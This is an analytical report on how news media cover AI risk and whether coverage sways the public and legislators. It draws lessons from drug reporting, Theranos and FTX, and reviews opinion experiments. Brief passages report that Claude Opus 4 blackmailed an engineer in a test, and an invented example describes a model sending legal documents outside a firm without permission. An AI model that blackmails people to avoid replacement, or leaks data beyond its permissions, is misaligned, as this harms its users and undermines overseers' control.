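| OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | The Lean check, but not the origin of the method | In some reports, the outside force | The proof is correct; credit is still disputed |
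| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in a test (May 2025) | The conditions in the system card, but not the result | In headlines, the fictional setting and lack of alternatives | Other companies' models did the same; no known case in real use |
| Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release (April 2026) | A few repaired flaws, but not the thousands claimed | Independent test results, which didn't exist yet | It was a real advance, though untested against active defenders |
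| OpenAI said nothing about the Medicare breach (June to September 2026) | Nothing until 24 September, then two interested parties' accounts | Much of the government's internal delay | OpenAI had a record of the breach 29 days before it told Australia |

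## What do drug reporting and earlier technology reporting show?

Like AI companies, drug companies announce products with their own test results, and researchers have graded thousands of news stories about them. Drug reporters have outside help that AI reporters mostly lack, including published trials and regulators that can keep a product off the market. The quality of drug coverage therefore gives some idea of how much AI coverage would improve if companies disclosed more. Coverage of two technology companies, Theranos and FTX, shows what can happen when reporters have to rely on a founder's word.

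### Half the fractures, or one patient in a hundred

On 22 May 1996, the evening news on ABC, NBC and CBS reported that a new osteoporosis drug, alendronate, could halve hip fractures. The CBS reporter called the results "almost miraculous". In the trial, 2% of untreated patients and 1% of treated patients broke a hip, so about 100 people had to take the drug for one of them to avoid a fracture. None of the three reports gave those rates, and only one mentioned stomach trouble as a possible side effect. None told viewers that the researcher on screen had received funding for the study from the drug's maker.

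*Coverage by the News Media of the Benefits and Risks of Medications* (Moynihan, Bero and colleagues, 2000) analysed 180 articles from 36 American newspapers and 27 television reports, all from 1994 to 1998. The stories covered the osteoporosis drug alendronate, the cholesterol drug pravastatin, and aspirin as a way to prevent heart disease. Of the 207 stories, 40% gave no figure for the drug's benefit. Among the 124 that did, 83% gave only the relative benefit, such as "half as many fractures". Of all the stories, 47% mentioned potential harms and 30% mentioned costs.

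The researchers also looked up the experts and studies that the stories cited. In 85 stories, at least one expert or study had a financial tie to the drug's manufacturer that a scientific publication had already disclosed. Reporters mentioned the tie in only 33 of those stories. The true number of ties was probably higher, since scientists don't disclose all of them.

Reporters' habits, or those of the scientists they read, seem to explain the flattering relative figures better than drug company influence does. Aspirin was an old drug without a patent, and only one of the 51 aspirin stories that cited an expert or study had a source with a known company tie. For the two newer drugs, alendronate and pravastatin, the share was about 70%. If company influence explained the relative figures, they should have been rarer in aspirin stories. But among stories that quantified the benefit, 85% of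 those on aspirin gave only the relative figure, compared with 87% for alendronate and 80% for pravastatin, though the groups are small.

Three preventive drugs are a narrow sample of medical news, but later research found similar gaps. Oxman, Larun and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of information in news media reports*, combined results from 18 studies of health news. They estimated that 40% of reports adequately covered potential harms, 22% dealt with conflicts of interest and 17% gave absolute effects. These estimates are rough, and the margin of error for conflicts of interest runs from 7% to 49%.

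### Ten questions about a health story

HealthNewsReview, an American website founded by the former CNN medical journalist Gary Schwitzer, turned such complaints into a standard test. It borrowed ten criteria from Media Doctor Australia, a project that included David Henry, one of Moynihan's co-authors. As Schwitzer (2024) lists them, reviewers checked whether a story:

- discussed costs
- quantified benefits
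- explained harms
- grasped the quality of the evidence
- avoided "disease-mongering", which means exaggerating a condition or treating normal life as an illness
- used independent sources and identified conflicts of interest
- compared the treatment with alternatives
- explained whether people could get it
- established whether it was really new
- went beyond the press release

The site's reviewers graded more than 2,600 stories. According to Nieman Lab, fewer than a third adequately discussed cost, and fewer than 40% adequately discussed harms or the quality of the evidence. The failures on cost are striking because almost any mention of cost earned a pass, as Schwitzer explained in AHCJ's *Implementing the '10 criteria' in your medical research reporting* (2019). Scores varied widely by outlet, with Vox averaging 4.46 stars out of five over 26 reviews and Fox News averaging 2.13 over 40.

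Excluding television, the only significant improvement between stories reviewed from 2005 to 2010 and those reviewed from 2010 to 2013 was in avoiding disease-mongering. Coverage of harms did not improve, and stories got worse at establishing whether a treatment was new. With television included, the average share of criteria met rose from just under half to almost 70%, but the site had stopped routinely reviewing television news in 2009, after concluding that it wasn't getting better.

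### The same questions for an AI launch

In an invented launch story, a company called Northfield releases a model, Larch 2, and a newspaper reports that it "halves serious mistakes in legal contracts". A law professor who tried the model early calls it "a turning point". Northfield describes Larch 2 as its safest model yet and promises it to customers within weeks.

The story leaves out several facts. According to Northfield's system card, the old model made a serious mistake in 4% of contracts and the new one in 2%, on a test Northfield wrote. In 3 of every 1,000 test runs, Larch 2 sent a document outside the law firm without permission. The professor is a paid adviser to Northfield.

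| Health criterion | Grade for the Larch 2 story | Change needed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benefit | Fails: gives "halves" without the 4% and 2% | None |
| Harms | Fails: repeats "safest" without a figure | Include harm to people who never chose to use the product |
| Independent sources and conflicts of interest | Fails: the only outsider is a paid adviser | Add early access and the outlet's own deals with AI companies |
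| More than a press release | Barely passes: the reporter found the professor | None |
| Availability | Passes | None |
| Costs | Fails: gives no price | Ask for the cost of a finished task, including human checking |
| Alternatives | Fails: compares Larch 2 only with Northfield's old model | Add rival models and a lawyer working without AI |
| Novelty | Fails: doesn't ask whether rivals already do as well | None |
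| Quality of evidence | Fails: doesn't mention who wrote the test | Needs new standards |
| Disease-mongering | Not applicable | Ask whether the story exaggerates a danger |

The quality of the evidence is the hardest criterion to adapt. Medicine has a rough ranking that reporters can learn quickly: a large randomised trial is stronger evidence than a correlation, and a correlation in people is usually stronger than a result in mice. AI has no accepted equivalent. A reporter would have to ask who wrote the test, whether the model could have seen the answers during training, how many attempts it had, and whether an outsider could repeat the result. The software around the model can also affect the score, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzle games showed.

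The harm figure also needs different treatment, because an AI model's failures add up across its users. A patient deciding whether to take a pill mainly needs to know their own chance of a side effect. A failure rate of 3 in 1,000 may look tolerable to one law firm, but if customers ran Larch 2 a million times a day and the test rate held in ordinary use, it would leak 3,000 documents daily. A good story would also mention that the test rate might not hold. Moynihan and colleagues made a similar exception for vaccines and seat belts, because a small absolute benefit to each person can add up to a large one for the population.

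### Theranos: the question the company wouldn't answer

Theranos claimed to have a machine that could run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In June 2014, Roger Parloff wrote a Fortune cover story on Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes and reported that the company offered 200 blood tests without a syringe. According to Arkansas Business, only about a dozen could run on the Theranos machine, and their results were unreliable.

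In *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) explains that he wrongly assumed Theranos used its own machines for all 214 tests listed on its website, because the company had never revealed that it also used ordinary machines for customers' tests. He made this mistake despite having interviewed Holmes several times, visited the company and seen what appeared to be validation studies for scores of tests, which he lacked the expertise to judge.

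Parloff also came close to the truth. Some customers had complained that Theranos drew their blood with a needle, so he asked Holmes why it did. She talked about "scaling" and capacity. When he asked again how needles would help with that, she said only that the question was getting into trade secrets. Parloff later regretted leaving these exchanges out of his article.

Theranos had an easy chance to correct the figure of 200 but never complained about it, according to Fortune (2015). In a *Letter to the Editor* (Buchanan and Task, 2015), the company's head of communications still insisted that Theranos had been honest with Parloff.

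Secrecy at Theranos also kept doubts out of print. In KFF Health News' *Reporter's Notebook*, a journalist describes trying the company's service, becoming suspicious and cancelling a planned feature. A Theranos lawyer promised that "significantly more than 50 percent" of tests used a finger prick but refused to say more. Readers heard about this only after Theranos faced accusations of massive fraud.

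Admiration for Holmes spread from one outlet to the next. In *The Fortune cover that may lead to a guilty verdict*, Roush (2021) quotes Paul Farhi of the Washington Post describing "a flood of equally awed and flawed stories" after Parloff's. Some of those reporters may have assumed that Fortune had already checked the facts. Fierce Biotech's *Who's (partly) to blame for Theranos' fallout?* repeats an argument from Vanity Fair that technology outlets avoid hard questions because they need executives for their conferences and fear losing early access. That incentive is plausible, but the argument isn't tied to any particular story about Theranos.

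John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal exposed Theranos in October 2015 with the help of former employees. The company had already stopped using its own methods for all but at most one test in mid-September, after an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States. This became public about a day after Carreyrou's first article.

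### FTX: a founder who always picked up the phone

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, treated reporters very differently. He took their calls, leaked them stories and talked about giving his fortune away. *Why Didn't More Reporters See This Coming?* (McCreesh, 2022) describes how he also put money into media organizations. Jeff John Roberts, who wrote a Fortune cover story asking whether Bankman-Fried was the next Warren Buffett, later admitted that he had been "charmed by his nerdy affect".

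Semafor, which disclosed that Bankman-Fried was one of its investors, compared coverage of FTX with coverage of Coinbase, a rival exchange. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, distrusted journalists and gave few interviews. On the same day in August 2022, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal published long articles that contrasted his management unfavourably with Bankman-Fried's. The Times took Coinbase's revenue from audited accounts, but for FTX it used a ballpark figure that Bankman-Fried had sent by email.

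Three months later, the trade site CoinDesk published details from the balance sheet of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Nearly $6 billion of its $14.6 billion in assets was in FTT, a digital token Bankman-Fried had designed for FTX, according to Blockworks' *FTX began to unravel one year ago today*. About 40% of Alameda's assets therefore depended on confidence in FTX. CoinDesk (2023) credits the document with bringing down a $32 billion business in nine days.

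Holmes refused to answer the important question, while Bankman-Fried answered questions freely. In both cases, reporters printed a number from the founder that no outsider had checked. This suggests that access mattered less than whether anyone could verify what the founder said. Admiration probably made verification seem less urgent, but we can't tell from two notorious failures how much it contributed. Reporters have also admired secretive founders whose products worked, and those cases don't prompt articles about failures in the reporting.

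At least some of Armstrong's bad press came from employees' complaints rather than from reporters punishing him for being unfriendly. Nathaniel Popper, who covered cryptocurrency for the Times, told Semafor that current and former Coinbase employees came to him with stories of discrimination after he reported on Armstrong's ban on political discussion at work.

*Crypto Twitter, mainstream media, and who really exposed FTX* (Roberts, 2023) defends the press, pointing out that CoinDesk operates like a traditional news outlet and that the Journal and Bloomberg also helped to expose Bankman-Fried. Roberts has a reputation to protect, but he is right about CoinDesk. Plenty of crypto coverage was sceptical, but Jessica Lessin of The Information wrote that journalists, including herself, had been so busy mocking useless crypto products that they neglected the risks of the huge financial system the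 industry had built.

### From cheerleading to hostility

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who now criticizes the "AI panic", began her academic career with a research fellowship to study why the technology press wasn't tough enough. She had previously worked in technology PR and then as a technology reporter. Weiss-Blatt (2021) writes that events in 2017 forced her to change the project.

She found that before 2017, the big technology companies got the most coverage when they launched products, went public or bought other firms. She calls this "product journalism". Scandals drew so much less attention that she had to search for them. A reporter quoted in USC Annenberg's *The reboot of tech PR* gave one reason in 2014, saying that companies invited those who wrote favourably about them but not critics.

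In 2017, reporters turned to Russian election interference on social media, harassment at Uber and the spread of false news. Weiss-Blatt describes the result as a "techlash", in which journalists went looking for harm. She thinks reporters' habit of following the most prestigious outlets helped spread the new attitude, as it had spread the old one. She also thinks the coverage lost its nuance and now portrayed technology as the force that ruins society.

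Her account of the change is convincing, but it doesn't establish that the hostile coverage was less accurate. The election interference was real, and Yahoo had lost data from three billion accounts. The date is also less certain than it looks, because the cheerleading seems to have faded well before 2017. ITIF (2017), a technology policy think tank, coded 250 articles from three leading American newspapers and found that the unequivocally positive share fell from 60% in 1986 to 16% in 2013. That is a drop from 15 articles to 4, so the exact size of the decline isn't reliable.

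Admiring coverage didn't end everywhere, either. Weiss-Blatt predicted in 2021 that enthusiasm for the largest technology and social media companies would not return. A year later, business reporters were comparing Bankman-Fried to Buffett. Distrust of Facebook evidently didn't make them as careful about a new company in another field. AI companies could likewise get admiring coverage from some reporters while others treat them as the next Facebook.

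### What outside checks give a reporter

A reporter covering a new drug can look for its trials in a public registry. Companies must register most drug trials, including the outcomes they plan to measure, so a reporter can see if a company has switched to a more flattering outcome or never published an unfavourable trial. Some companies post their results late or not at all, but a reporter doesn't have to rely on the company's account of what it tested. In the United States, the FDA must also approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, and the label must list known side effects.

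AI companies have no such registry. They can run many tests and publish only the results they like, and they still write the system cards for their own products. Governments have begun to add outside checks, though most of these were new or incomplete in December 2026.

State laws now require some disclosures that used to be voluntary. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes developers of the most powerful models disclose how they manage serious risks, and lets government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have similar laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California wants to collect evidence before it settles on stricter rules. It also argues that the state still needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information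 about serious incidents. An incident report to a government may not reach reporters quickly, as the Medicare breach showed.

Federal testing of AI models is voluntary and gives reporters less information. In August 2026, the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It asks companies to share powerful models with the government before release. A month later, the White House still hadn't published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the federal testing centre, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, were informally answering to the White House. A reporter who hears that a model has "passed government tests" may therefore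 be unable to find out what the tests were or how independent the testers were.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. California passed laws in September to set standards for such auditors, but the state's registry of them does not have to be fully running until January 2029, according to *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* (de Boer). FTX also had an auditor, which Semafor described as little-known and unorthodox, so reporters should ask who an AI company's auditor is and whether its findings will be public.

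Better outside checks will help AI reporters only if the reporters use the results. All three networks left out the fracture rates that the alendronate trial had measured, and most newspaper and television reports omitted the financial ties that scientific publications had disclosed. But outside checks also give a determined reporter something to find, as the FDA's inspection of Theranos did. AI coverage needs both these checks and newsrooms with time to read the results.

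### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort, and the health studies, which count how often reporters disclose a tie, show that they could do it much more often. But the studies don't test whether disclosure changes how readers judge a claim. Many readers may not notice a disclosure, just as many missed the labels in the sponsored-article experiment. Disclosure could still work by embarrassing an editor into finding another source. *Trust but Verify* discloses ties well. Its list of contributors shows that one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and two writers have joined the foundation Coefficient Giving.

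There is more data on reviewing stories after publication, but no clear proof that it works. HealthNewsReview's scores rose mostly because it changed what it reviewed, and it had no comparison group of outlets it didn't review. Schwitzer says some reporters used the criteria to stop editors from cutting important details. Others resented the reviews. Maggie Fox of NBC News called the site's tone "mean-spirited" and objected that its reviews called for more background than a short news story could hold.

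Reviews are also expensive. At its peak, HealthNewsReview had a budget of $800,000 a year and published about a dozen articles a week, or roughly $1,300 per article if budget and output peaked at the same time. Schwitzer refused money from the health industry, and regular publication stopped in December 2018 when his grants ran out. A similar project for AI news would struggle to find a funder with no stake in AI.

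Science media centres are press offices that collect scientists' comments on breaking news and send them to reporters before stories are published, which makes an outside opinion almost as easy to get as an executive's. That should help reporters quote independent sources on launch day, but good evidence that the centres improve stories is hard to find. A centre for AI would also have to check its experts' ties to companies, or it might supply more industry views attributed to academics.

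The case for training reporters is mostly common sense, backed by a little indirect evidence. Among the stories in Moynihan's sample that quantified a benefit, 9 of the 34 in leading national newspapers gave both relative and absolute figures, compared with 9 of the 90 elsewhere. Those newspapers presumably had more specialist reporters. But they mentioned harms no more often than the others, so expertise may improve how reporters present numbers without changing what they think to ask. Training also raises the question of who pays for it, as the dispute over the Tarbell fellowships showed.

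Guidelines and checklists cost the least. After FTX collapsed, the Reuters Institute's *Crucial questions every journalist should ask when covering crypto* offered reporters a list based on the industry's scandals. Its main advice is to ask more questions. No trial seems to have tested whether such lists change what newsrooms publish, though it would be easy to give one to half of a group of reporters and compare their stories with those of the other half.

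Oxman and colleagues would put more effort into teaching the public to judge health claims. They have an interest in that answer because they are involved in a project that does this. Such teaching would also help less with AI, where even specialists can't check many of the claims. The most practical suggestion comes from Parloff's regret about the exchanges he left out. If he had printed his question about the needles alongside Holmes's answer and the appeal to trade secrets, readers in 2014 would have known exactly what Theranos wouldn't explain. An AI reporter can do the same with any test result a company won't let outsiders check.

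## Does news coverage change what the public believes about AI risk?

Experiments show that reading a few headlines can change how people judge the dangers of AI, at least when they are surveyed minutes later. It is much harder to establish whether years of real coverage have changed what whole countries believe. Coverage could make people notice AI as an issue, change how likely they think harm is, or make them want more regulation, and it could have one of these effects without the others. For example, someone who becomes convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe may still think that government rules would make things worse.

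### How worried are people?

Americans became much more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023, and have stayed about as worried since. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, regularly asks adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 38% said it did in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 52% in June 2026, when only 9% were more excited than concerned. Concern among young adults is still rising, and so is worry about job losses.

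Other polls use different questions, so there is no single percentage of people who are "worried". *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 69% of US adults expected AI to weaken human bonds. In an October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. Many people abroad are pessimistic too, according to a survey of 37 countries reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

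### Noticing AI as an issue

Agenda-setting may be the most plausible of the three effects, but it has the least experimental support. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to see AI news and then checked days later whether they ranked AI higher among their country's problems.

The jump in Pew's figures after 2022 may reflect the boom in AI coverage after ChatGPT appeared that November, the fact that many people tried ChatGPT themselves in those months, or both. Pew also asked how AI made people feel, not how important they thought it was. In a European survey, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) linked awareness of EU regulation to interest in AI and to actively searching for information. Reading about AI may have taught these people about the rules, or they may have read about it because they already cared.

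*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses survey data from five countries to argue that campaigners can make AI a bigger political issue by talking about everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. This is a reasonable guess about what gets people's attention, but testing it would take an experiment with real news coverage.

### Judging how likely harm is

The evidence is better on beliefs about harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risk, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the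 style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. If the answers had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 1.2 points, which would be typical for such a scale, the effects were a little over 0.2 standard deviations. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

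The question's wording makes the result harder to interpret. Readers rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so some may have raised their ratings because they now thought AI could cause a disaster, without thinking that it would. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and separated capability from likelihood in the later studies.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics of the industry argue, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second study, existential-risk headlines lowered ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. People in every group thought the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones. *Anthropomorphism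 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that these results leave open whether extinction talk draws funding or regulators' attention away from present harms.

A common complaint about journalists is that they describe AI in human terms. A more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned Americans to read articles that used such terms ("how they think") or the same articles without them. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions of AI.

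Another 97 people in that experiment read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their beliefs about AI replacing workers hardly changed, and the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and asked different questions about safety testing before and after, so the change in questions may explain part of the drop in confidence. They also excluded people who failed a reading test, so ordinary readers, who skim, would probably react less.

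The largest change was among people who had chosen to attend a book talk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience, whose median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The event included a two-sided conversation, and the people who already knew most about the subject changed their estimates least. But the study had no control group, and the audience was hardly typical of the public, since its median estimate was already 50% before the talk.

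Readers can also notice an article's slant without changing their minds. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), which reports an experiment on robots that work alongside people in factories, found that readers rated positive news articles more favourably than negative ones. That alone doesn't show that the articles changed what readers thought about the robots.

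### Supporting regulation

Reading about a harm seems to change beliefs about it much more than it changes support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read either nothing or a short text about AI and the environment. Some texts described how AI could save energy, and others how much electricity it uses. Each came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated their beliefs about the environment and their support for regulation on scales from −100 to 100.

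| Opinion | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| AI companies need stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 (significant only with control variables) |

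The negative text increased support for regulation by less than a fifth as much as it changed beliefs about the environment. Even that increase is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test because they had predicted the direction of the effect, and the result would have fallen just short of significance in a two-sided test. The positive text had a much larger effect on support for subsidies, perhaps because the text and the subsidies were both about saving energy in buildings. A journalist's text and a scientist's text changed people's beliefs by similar amounts.

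Electricity use is a simpler and less frightening subject than a loss of control over AI, so the figures may not apply to coverage of that risk. But coverage of any danger may have limited room to increase support for regulation, because so many people already want it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found strong support in all of them. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. Frightening news might therefore increase demand for regulation, though the American experiment suggests that much of the effect on people's beliefs does not extend to their views on policy.

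Support for regulating AI also crosses party lines in the United States. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov in November and December 2025, and LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a similar conclusion from a survey by the Annenberg center at the University of Pennsylvania, which also found that 49% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them.

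### From a few readers to a whole country

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations sounds abstract, so suppose that half of the public believes AI will probably cause serious harm. Many of the people who don't believe it are close to changing their minds. If opinions follow a bell curve, an article with this effect would raise the share of believers among its readers from 50% to about 58%. If one person in ten reads it, the change in the whole population is

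*0.1 × 8 percentage points = 0.8 percentage points*

If half of the 0.8-point effect fades within a week, 0.4 points remain. The one-half figure is a guess, because the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Brodeur and colleagues all measured opinions soon after people read the texts. A poll of about 3,500 people has a margin of error of almost two points, so it couldn't reliably detect a change of either size.

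The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 62% of Americans were not in that group, so coverage that reached one person in ten could have added at most 6.2 points, even if it had persuaded every reader. If coverage reached everyone, two effects of 0.2 standard deviations would have been enough to produce the full rise, as long as they added up and lasted.

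AI news was hard to avoid in 2023, so this is possible. But these experiments didn't test whether a second frightening article adds to the effect of the first. People also read favourable stories, which push opinion the other way.

### Why are people worried if companies lead the news?

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, which suggests that people don't simply absorb the optimism of the companies that supply so much AI news.

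Most of the US public doesn't share the expectations of Anthropic's staff about what AI will be able to do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic published the comparison and polled its own employees, 1,334 of whom responded. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel that people choose to join. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, the analysis left out people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of the public sample depending on the question. Counting them would lower the 39% to somewhere between 31% and 34%.

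The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. Staff may have better information about the future because they use the newest models every day, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to take a job at Anthropic.

The public's expectations can change quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and announced its Navier–Stokes proof. News of those events may have caused the increase, though the survey can't rule out other causes.

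A company that convinces people its model can do their jobs may frighten them. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

Jobs are probably the public's largest worry about AI. In Anthropic's survey of the public, 64% feared job losses, and The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* described this as the dominant fear. McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's occupations and their support for regulation, and take this as a sign that many kinds of workers share the concern. News may still contribute, since people can learn about AI layoffs from newspapers as well as from colleagues.

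Using AI doesn't seem to calm people much. Weekly use of chatbots rose from 52% of US adults in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026, according to Rainie and Anderson, while concern in Pew's surveys stayed almost flat. Use also gives people new reasons to worry. Among users, 51% said they sometimes felt lazy when using a chatbot, 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on it, and 22% had felt manipulated. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* found hope and alarm in the same people, though they were all Claude users who had agreed to an interview. But *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that concern did vary with whether people had used a chatbot and how much they trusted science.

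Films are a poor explanation for the sudden rise in concern, because *The Terminator* had been frightening people since 1984. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, found that pictures of menacing film AIs didn't change support for AI by themselves, though they did affect how people responded to accompanying text. Seeing one picture is a weak substitute for watching films for years, and those years of films could still make a news story about dangerous AI easier to imagine.

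The effect of social media is harder to separate from that of the news because the same stories and arguments appear in both. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI, and treated ways of describing AI as moving between journalists, the industry and the public. Some posts come from influencers paid by political groups. An experiment that changed how much AI material people saw in their feeds could measure social media's effect, but nobody seems to have run one.

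AI companies' warnings probably explain only a little of the public's concern about AI. The experiments suggest that such warnings can make catastrophe seem more plausible, but people worry more about immediate harms. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, yet the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was only two percentage points higher that June than in 2025.

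Distrust may explain why companies' promises persuade so few people. LeoDex reports that 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43% who trust independent experts. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, but their analysis compared people who saw similar levels of risk. If distrust makes people see more risk, and therefore want more rules, this method would miss part of the effect of distrust.

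People who dismiss a company's promises may still believe its warnings, because a company seems to have little to gain by calling its own product dangerous. Brodeur and colleagues compared only scientists and journalists as messengers, so their study doesn't show whether a warning alarms people more when it comes from a company. To test that, researchers would need to show readers the same warning attributed to an AI executive, an independent scientist and a campaigner.

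## Does news coverage change what legislators believe and do about AI?

Suppose a senator reads that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in a test, and a week later gives a speech calling for an AI safety law. The story may have changed the senator's mind, or constituents may have read it and phoned the senator's office. The senator may also have already wanted the law and used the story as an example. The speech could be the same in each case, so counting speeches that mention AI news can't show whether the news changed anything. The difference matters because a company that shapes coverage has much more power over the law if news changes legislators' minds than if it only gives them examples.

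### Speeches respond to news more than laws do

Most research on whether news coverage influences legislators is about subjects other than AI. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of whether coverage affects which issues politicians take up. Almost half found a strong effect, while seven found a weak one or hardly any. Much of the disagreement came from what the researchers counted as political attention. Those who found strong effects had counted speeches, press briefings and other public statements, while those who looked at legislation and spending found much weaker effects.

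Walgrave and Van Aelst call statements and hearings symbolic responses to news coverage, and new laws and budgets substantial ones. A politician can comment on a story within hours, but a bill needs votes, staff and money, and reporters have often turned to other stories before it passes. Politicians also treat the news as a guide to what voters care about. A legislator who sees a week of frightening AI headlines may assume that constituents are frightened, even if few of them read the stories. Walgrave and Van Aelst expect politicians to rely less on the news to judge public opinion when many polls are available, as they now are on AI.

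In some ways, legislators should be more open to media influence on AI than on most subjects. Walgrave and Van Aelst expect news to matter more on new issues, where politicians have not yet taken a position, and on problems that people can't observe for themselves. Few legislators can check whether a model can break into a computer network. Walgrave and Van Aelst also expect news to matter less when it is ambiguous and offers no obvious solution, which describes a lot of reporting on AI risk. They cite a 1983 experiment by Cook and colleagues as the one direct test of whether news affects politicians as it affects other people. Policymakers who watched a television news report came to see its subject as more important and government action as more urgent.

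Coverage and legislation can also rise together because reporters write about what legislators are doing. Wlezien and Soroka (2023), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, tested which comes first, using US federal spending on defence, welfare and health from 1980 to 2018. They used software to count sentences about spending increases in 17 newspapers and subtracted those about decreases. They then compared this net count with budgets and with surveys of whether people thought the government was spending too much or too little.

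Wlezien and Soroka found that newspaper coverage of defence spending mostly followed public opinion and budget decisions. Coverage early in the fiscal year predicted that year's budget change about as strongly as public opinion did. But this effect disappeared when they included more recent coverage, while the evidence that newspapers follow opinion and policy held up much better. AI is a newer subject than defence spending, and Wlezien and Soroka accept that coverage may matter more in other areas. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat a simultaneous rise in AI stories and AI bills as evidence that the stories caused the bills.

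### An experiment on 7,300 legislators

The most relevant experiment on AI, reported in Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), tested what makes legislators pay attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six randomly chosen messages, with an invitation to a webinar about AI. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

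Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% relative to the control message, so if 10 in every 100 legislators had engaged after the control message, 13 would have engaged after a story. Expert information did about as well as stories. Messages about social and ethical effects worked as well as those about economics and geopolitics for legislators in both parties. Legislators from states with no AI laws were more likely to engage, which fits the idea that politicians are more open to information about new issues.

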